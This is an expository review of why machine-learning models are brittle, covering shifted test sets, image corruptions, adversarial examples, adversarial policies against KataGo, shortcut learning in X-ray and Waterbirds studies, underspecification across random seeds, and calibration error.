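Applying the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to a model's accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), where s is the model's skill and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test's difficulty. This value increases linearly with s. The same is true for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so the transformed accuracies on the two tests are linearly related. If σ = 1 on both tests, raising the mean difficulty by half a unit would lower an accuracy of 82.9% to 72.5% and one of 56.5% to 42.5%. The observed accuracies were 72.2% and 44.0%.

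ImageNetV2 fits the definition of brittleness fairly well. People would hardly notice the change, and in a parallel study on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the pictures hardest for the models did not significantly lower people's accuracy. The models' drop in accuracy was moderate, though, and predictable from their original scores.

More recent work has largely confirmed the link between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes images along a continuous scale, found the same correlation. Larger models lost less accuracy in its tests, but their higher original accuracy explained the advantage. In one family of models, the correlation between size and accuracy on changed images was negative (−0.36) after controlling for original accuracy. However, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that predicting new accuracy from original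 accuracy can give spurious results for models trained on uncurated text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text.

### Noise, blur and snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image models on corruptions that people notice but can usually cope with. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, including camera noise, blur, frost, fog, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. Models are not allowed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how they handle corruptions they haven't seen before.

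"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" distinguishes between how many errors a model makes on damaged images and how many more it makes because of the damage. The paper's main finding depends on this distinction. It reports both measures as percentages of AlexNet's result, and lower is better.

| Model | Error on clean pictures | Error on damaged pictures, relative to AlexNet | Increase in error from damage, relative to AlexNet |
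|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures because it was more accurate overall, but damage raised its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs, despite years of rising accuracy. The last three rows show that newer and larger networks did reduce this added error. All these models date from before training on web-scale data became common.

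A companion test used sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly at each step. When the scale changed, a ResNet-18's top answer differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. That is between four and five switches over 30 steps, while a person would see the same object throughout. These switches are clearer evidence of brittleness than errors on the heaviest snow or blur in ImageNet-C, which can hide much of the picture.

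The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who say ImageNet-C, a benchmark of damaged pictures, understates robustness in many real uses. The benchmark treats each picture as the first the model has seen with that kind of damage. A camera on a foggy road would send thousands of foggy pictures in a row, and a system could use the early ones to adjust.

### Changes chosen to cause an error

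Corruptions such as snow and blur don't depend on the model, but an attacker can search for the small change that harms a model most. The result is an adversarial example, an input that differs very slightly from one the model handles correctly but that it gets wrong. Tests on corruptions measure a model's average accuracy across many kinds of damage, while adversarial tests measure its accuracy under the worst change within a stated limit.

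In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described a quick way to make these examples. The attacker calculates whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the model's loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Changing each pixel of an ImageNet photograph by about the smallest brightness step in a standard image file was enough to alter a network's answer. They also trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel changed by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily.

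One explanation is that many tiny effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker then changes each input by 0.05.

If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score. Together they add

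10,000 × 0.0005 = 5

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total is the standard deviation of a sum of 10,000 independent terms of ±0.0005:

√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05

Each input moves the same distance in both cases, but the aligned changes have 100 times the effect on the score. Suppose the model converts a score z into a probability of "cat" with the common formula 1/(1 + e^−z), and a photograph of a dog scores −2, which gives a probability of 12%. Random changes would typically leave the probability between about 11% and 12.5%. Aligned changes would raise the score to 3 and the probability to 95%.

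The attacker does not need the full 0.05. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that the distance from an input to a linear model's decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that length is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so an input with a score of −2 lies at distance 2. The attacker can reach the boundary by changing each of the 10,000 input values by only 0.02.

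The arithmetic also explains why training with random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, and it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

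High dimension alone does not make a model vulnerable. If typical cats and dogs differed by 0.5 in every input, in the direction of the weights' signs, their scores would be 50 apart and a shift of 5 would seldom change the classification. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear models are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples, although its experiments supported the linear explanation for the networks it studied.

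Neural networks are also not linear, but the explanation requires only that they be nearly linear around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this by calculating exactly how a network's output changes along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. The slope changed more often in that direction than in random ones. This counts against the strict form of the explanation, in which the two images lie in one linear region. A function can still rise steadily through many slight changes in slope, so the idea that small effects accumulate may still hold. A 2023 survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reported that researchers had not agreed on the cause.

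Not everyone regards an adversarial example as a sign of brittleness. Lohn points out that a car enthusiast can easily drain a car's brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle because of that. Natural conditions such as snow are not designed to fool a classifier, so results on rebuilt test sets and common damage are more relevant for a system that no one has a reason to attack.

### Useful but fragile features

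The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights follow real patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so a model will rely on useful features that are fragile.

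The researchers tested this by training models on pictures whose labels looked wrong. An attack program imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog, for example, until an existing model classified it as a cat. The researchers then labelled the picture "cat". They built a training set this way, trained a new model on it, and tested that model on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new model must have learned from patterns in the alterations that also occur in real pictures. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first model, the new model should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures from a given category received the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The new model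 was still right on 43.7% of ordinary pictures.

An invented example shows how this account fits with the linear one. It uses the same 10,000 inputs and weights, and each input averages 0.02 in the direction of the correct answer, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Any single input provides almost no evidence, but together they give an average score of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 in favour of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1, so the model is right about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who moves each input by 0.05 in the wrong direction changes its average from +0.02 to −0.03. The average score falls from 2 to −3, and the model is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attack works because of the weights, even though they were a sensible response to the training data.

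On this view, adversarial examples are one result of models' tendency to use any cue that predicts the answer in training. This tendency would also explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data pick up similar fragile features.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile features are generally useful, reasoning that if they were, a model should be able to learn good all-purpose representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. This distinction revises the 2019 paper's title more than its evidence, because Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other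 causes and cited some that did not use such features.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture enemy groups by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo was the strongest freely available program when researchers first attacked it. It learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because each version plays an opponent that is trying to beat it.

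In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network for any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It made only legal moves. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented early passing and trained the attacker again.

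The new attacker used a different trick, inducing KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo playing without look-ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games even against the original KataGo examining ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

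The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, so the weakness was not easy to find. Once it was known, however, people could exploit it too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

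Here the rules, the board and the best move in each position stayed the same, but the opponent steered the game towards kinds of position that self-play seldom produces. Whether this is a small change depends on the measure, since such positions may be very rare in self-play but an amateur handles them easily.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this type. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against a new version. After further training, the attacker used a slightly altered ring to win 47% of games against that version when it searched about 4,000 positions per move.

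Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then studied three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued practice on ring positions. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker. New attackers still succeeded against both:

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
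|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Sacrifice trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

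The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes its input differently. Ring attacks beat it as well, which suggests that the fault is not specific to one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn how to judge a ring.

The nine-round experiment matches the definition of brittleness most closely. The final program lost only a few games in a hundred to the attackers it had practised against, but it lost most of its games to a new attacker whose ring had a different shape. That difference barely affects how hard the position is for a person. The defences still helped somewhat. When the final program examined many positions per move, attacking it took more computation than attacking the original had.

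Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs could be unusual. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports related weaknesses in five self-play methods across seven settings, mostly small versions of poker. Its attacker has more power than a Go opponent because it can remove some of the victim's moves. In one family of poker games, the advantage of choosing which moves to remove over removing them at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the victims' performance.

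## Why models rely on cues that fail elsewhere

Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the label, even if the cue has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image model that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach.

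Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A held-out test with the same layout cannot distinguish between these rules because they all give the right answers on it.

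### When a cue predicts better than the real feature

Suppose that a model must tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training pictures. The background, grass or sand, agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The animal's shape, as far as the model can make it out, agrees in 90%. If the two err independently, the training pictures divide as follows:

| Background points to | Shape points to | Share of training pictures |
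|---|---|---|
| Right animal | Right animal | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |
| Right animal | Wrong animal | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% |
| Wrong animal | Right animal | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% |
| Wrong animal | Wrong animal | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% |

Shape and background conflict in 14% of pictures, and the background is right in about two thirds of those. The best predictor for the training data therefore follows the background whenever they conflict. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that uses only shape.

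Now suppose a zoo uses both models, and its cows and camels are each as likely to stand on grass as on sand. The model that relies on background is right 50% of the time. The model that relies on shape is still right 90% of the time, although it scored lower on the held-out test.

Using both cues lowers the training loss, but a model that does so still follows the background when the two conflict. With the −log p loss, the lowest possible average loss in training is about 0.33 using shape alone, 0.20 using the background alone and 0.12 using both. At the zoo, the model that uses both has an average loss of 0.79. This is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving each animal a probability of 50%, because it is often confident and wrong.

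A model still does better by following the background wherever the background agrees with the label more than 90% of the time.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Chest X-rays provide a similar example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

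A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia in the combined collection. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image with more than 99.9% accuracy for both Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

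To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
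|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each of the training hospitals, the network did about as well on patients from Indiana as on patients from those hospitals. The more the pneumonia rates differed, the better the network did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana.

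The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure, 0.641, runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The inflated scores at the familiar hospitals are therefore better established than any harm to performance elsewhere. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on either one alone (0.756 and 0.725), although the confidence intervals overlap. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled images, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

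Geirhos and colleagues say the network learned little about pneumonia, which seems too strong. Identifying the hospital doesn't help predict which patients within it have pneumonia, yet the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Part of its performance at Mount Sinai may have come from recognizing the scanner, because the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after examining images by hand.

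Some misleading cues work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might score well wherever doctors use these tubes but still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing the network at new hospitals might not reveal this problem.

### Birds on the wrong background

In the X-ray and zoo examples, the shortcut predicts the label better than the model's reading of the real feature. Models also use shortcuts that predict the label less well. An example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, appeared in front of water, and 95% of landbirds appeared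 in front of forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

The bird always determines the label, so a rule based on the bird would be right every time, while a rule based on the background would be right 95% of the time. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified essentially all the training pictures correctly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup of inputs where it does worst. They did the same for two other tasks, using a language model for the second.

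| Task | Misleading cue | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Whether the person is a man or a woman | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Words such as "never" and "nothing" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The sentence task has this cue because the paid workers who wrote its examples often used negative words to write contradictions.

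In a shorter run, the bird network's average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through the training data. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% and 0%, so the network appears to have learned the background first. With further training it fitted every exception, but often by memorising particular pictures, since it still failed on many new ones of the same kind.

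Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves, so the results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. They built the dataset to test methods that train a model to do better on the group where it performs worst, and these methods did improve accuracy on that group.

### Why gradient training prefers simple cues

A perfect rule was available in Waterbirds, so the data alone do not explain why the network used the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied the same puzzle in a model simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has 300 inputs. One, the shortcut, equals 10y in 90% of training examples and −10y in the rest. Another, the real feature, always equals y. The other 298 are random noise. The model scores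 each example with a weighted sum of its inputs and predicts +1 if the score is positive.

Each step of gradient training changes every weight in proportion to how quickly that change lowers the loss. If the weights start at zero, the first change to each is proportional to the average of y times its input. This average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the real feature, so the shortcut's weight grows eight times as much. Its input is also ten times as large, so its effect on the score grows 80 times as much.

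The model must then correctly classify the examples in which the shortcut indicates the wrong label. It could do this by relying more on the real feature or by using the noise, which has a different pattern in each example. Once the model can classify every training example correctly, gradient training approaches, up to an overall scale, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that put every example's score at least 1 on the correct side of zero.

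This solution can strongly favour the shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 examples, ten of which are exceptions to the shortcut, and 10,000 noise inputs. A model that uses only the real feature needs a weight of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only about 0.13 on it, because the shortcut's values are large. It also needs many tiny weights on the noise inputs to memorise the ten exceptions, but the sum of all its squared weights is about 0.02.

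Puli and colleagues proved that the solution depends more on the shortcut than on the real feature if the shortcut is reliable enough, its values are large enough and there are enough noise inputs. In their experiment, the model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the shortcut pointed the wrong way 90% of the time, it classified fewer than 40% of examples correctly. It was right on about 90% of the examples where the shortcut still worked and about 30% of the others.

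The factor of 10 stands for a cue that is easy to learn, so the analysis assumes that some cues are easier to learn without explaining which ones. Other experiments suggest that neural networks tend to rely on cues that need only a simple rule. The 2020 paper *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* used data in which several features could each predict the label, and ranked the features by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes would need. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' AUC to 0.5. Scrambling all the more complex features left it at 1.0, which showed that the networks had not used them at all.

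Those datasets were partly or wholly artificial, because it is hard to say what counts as a separate feature in an ordinary photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) therefore formally defined the preference for simple rules and established it for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in practical use. This preference can be useful, because simple rules often work well on new data, but it causes harm when the simplest rule that fits the training data is the wrong one.

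### Texture and shape

People recognise a cat mostly by its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their output from small patches of an image, do the same. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

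Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. Answers that matched neither were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

A network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. One that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the correct category among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet's test pictures. Researchers made a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. On this version, the same small-patch design scored only 10.0%, even after training on it. A ResNet-50 trained on the painted pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time in the original test. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion the researchers tried better than a ResNet-50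 trained on ordinary ImageNet, apart from blurring.

More recent work disputes the emphasis on texture. Making a network choose between two conflicting cues shows which one it follows, but not how much it depends on either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and measured the effect. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape (the form of small parts), and that newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence considerably. Medical image models depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Both studies are consistent with older networks using small details more than an object's overall form, but "texture bias" no longer seems accurate as a general description.

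### The tank detector

In the most famous story about shortcuts, which probably never happened, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly, but then someone noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects many versions of the tank story and finds that they contradict one another. In some, the network tells tanks from empty forest, and in others it tells American tanks from Russian ones. The versions also disagree about whether it really detected clouds, the time of day, the trees or the way a laboratory developed the film. None leads back to a primary source. The essay suggests that the story began with a question about early neural network research that the computer scientist Edward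 Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It also suggests that the researchers had chosen their photographs carefully enough to avoid the problem.

A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, comes from a real study. Retellings often leave out that the researchers trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people could spot the fault with the help of a tool that explains a model's answers. The X-ray study is a better example to cite, because nobody designed that network to fail and the researchers directly tested the explanation for its failure.

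### Models that differ only in their random seed

Sometimes the training data neither favour the shortcut nor rule it out. If the background and the animal's shape had both matched the label in every training picture, a model could have used either one and scored 100% on the held-out test. Underspecification means that the training data and test score do not determine which of several differently behaving models the training process produces.

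In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish underspecified problems from those in which the data favour a shortcut. If the data favour the shortcut, every well-trained model should have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, models trained in the same way can have different faults, and small choices that nobody thought important can determine which ones.

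Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they remain infectious. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. When a computer program fits β and D to early data, its forecast depends on the values from which it starts its search.

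For neural networks, the researchers varied the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the initial parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and completed its training 30 times. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. These included the strongest level of damage in ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

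| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little or no indication of its accuracy on damaged ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16.0% of ordinary pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures.

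However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures. The model lost about 56 points, and even a copy two standard deviations above the average would have lost more than 50. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the training data, so their experiment may understate how widely those models differ. But it does not show that any of those models would have done well on these pictures.

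The differences were larger, relative to the average, in a test of gender stereotypes. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, from scratch five times and then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human judgements on the ordinary test, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some models had learned the stereotype much more strongly than others, although all had similar scores on the ordinary test.

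The same problem can affect medical systems. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The researchers found weaker evidence of a similar effect across skin types in a dermatology model, and called it exploratory.

Larger language models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models diverged early in training, then larger ones became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Predictions also matched more closely on common words than on rare ones. Models with similar predictions on ordinary text can still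 differ on unfamiliar inputs, so this finding does not settle how they would behave on stress tests. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs for studying such questions, though the largest model has only 410 million parameters.

### Are the data to blame?

One could object that all these faults lie in the data and not in learning, so engineers should collect better data and leave the training methods alone. The network that detected hospitals learned a cue that did predict pneumonia in its training data. Equalising the pneumonia rates removed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals without any change to the network. Replacing the textures in ImageNet raised ResNet-50's reliance on shape from 22% to 81%, also with the same design.

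The objection is convincing when the shortcut is the best available predictor of the label, because a method that aims only to predict well on the training distribution should then use it. But in Waterbirds and in the model of Puli and colleagues, the real feature predicted the label perfectly, and training still favored the shortcut. Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded ever higher scores on examples already classified correctly. They proved that a simple model with fewer inputs than training examples must use only the real feature if its scores are equally far on the correct side for every example. Their modified losses also reduced shortcut learning in image and language tasks without changing the data.

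A network's design also affects which cues it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from using position to tell stars from moons. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple rules can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the model to learn. In the experiments with random seeds, models trained on the same data behaved differently.

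To improve the data, developers would also have to know which cues to remove. Many shortcuts come from real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass, and collecting more photographs in the same way will reproduce them. Others are hard for people to see, such as the differences that let a model identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray. The data determine which shortcuts are available, but the training method and the network's design influence whether a model uses them, so changing either can help.

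### Shortcuts in language and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far larger and more varied data than Waterbirds, but they still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a 2025 study, started from questions about real pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and models picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading association, and the researchers checked these with artificial pictures. The resulting test has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of association. The best of the 15 models tested was right 37.1% of the time.

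The researchers built the test from one model's mistakes, so that figure does not estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use, but it does show that the same associations misled other models. Further training on artificial examples of misleading associations raised accuracy to 78.40%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general, including kinds absent from the extra training.

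These models can use shortcuts other than a picture's background. *TopoPerception* (2025) points out that the wording of a question may contain enough information to answer it without the picture. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that connect a single noun or colour in the question directly to a likely answer and ignore how the objects are arranged. Models can also answer from general knowledge instead of the picture. To test for this, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses pictures of 91 familiar animals with one extra leg each, so a model that relies on general knowledge will give the wrong number of legs.

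Researchers have begun to look for shortcuts in language models' actions as well as their answers. Some models learn from rewards when to call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that these models can learn to associate a tool with an incidental cue in the request instead of a need for the tool. The paper proposes a reward that depends on whether the tool was necessary, which is meant to remove the advantage of following the cue.

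## How brittleness differs from hallucination, miscalibration and pursuing the wrong goal

A wrong answer alone does not show that a model is brittle, because a model can also be wrong on inputs just like its training data. Hallucination, miscalibration and pursuing the wrong goal may look the same as brittleness to a user, but testers need different evidence to identify each one.

| Term | Question | What a tester needs |
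|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | How much does performance fall when the inputs change? | Results on familiar inputs and on slightly changed ones |
| Calibration | Does the model's confidence match how often it is right? | Many predictions, with their confidence scores and the correct answers |
| Hallucination | Is the generated content true, or supported by its source? | One output, and the facts or the source |
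| Goal misgeneralisation | Does a system that still acts competently pursue the intended end? | Its behaviour where the intended goal and other goals call for different actions |

### Four cases of 1,000 predictions

The most common measure of calibration in deep learning is expected calibration error (ECE), according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). To calculate it, a tester sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence. If bin s holds n_s predictions, with an average confidence of conf_s and a share acc_s of right answers, then

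ECE = Σ (n_s / N) × |acc_s − conf_s|

In each of these invented cases, a model makes 1,000 predictions and gives them all the same confidence, so there is only one bin.

| Inputs | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 90% | 0 | Calibrated |
| Familiar | 600 | 90% | 0.30 | Miscalibrated without any shift |
| Slightly changed | 500 | 50% | 0 | Brittle but calibrated |
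| Slightly changed | 500 | 90% | 0.40 | Brittle and miscalibrated |

In the last two cases the model was right 90% of the time before the inputs changed, so it is equally brittle in both. The difference in stated confidence matters to anyone who uses the scores. A hospital that sends every reading with less than 80% confidence to a doctor would catch all 500 errors if the model stated 50%, and none if it still stated 90%.

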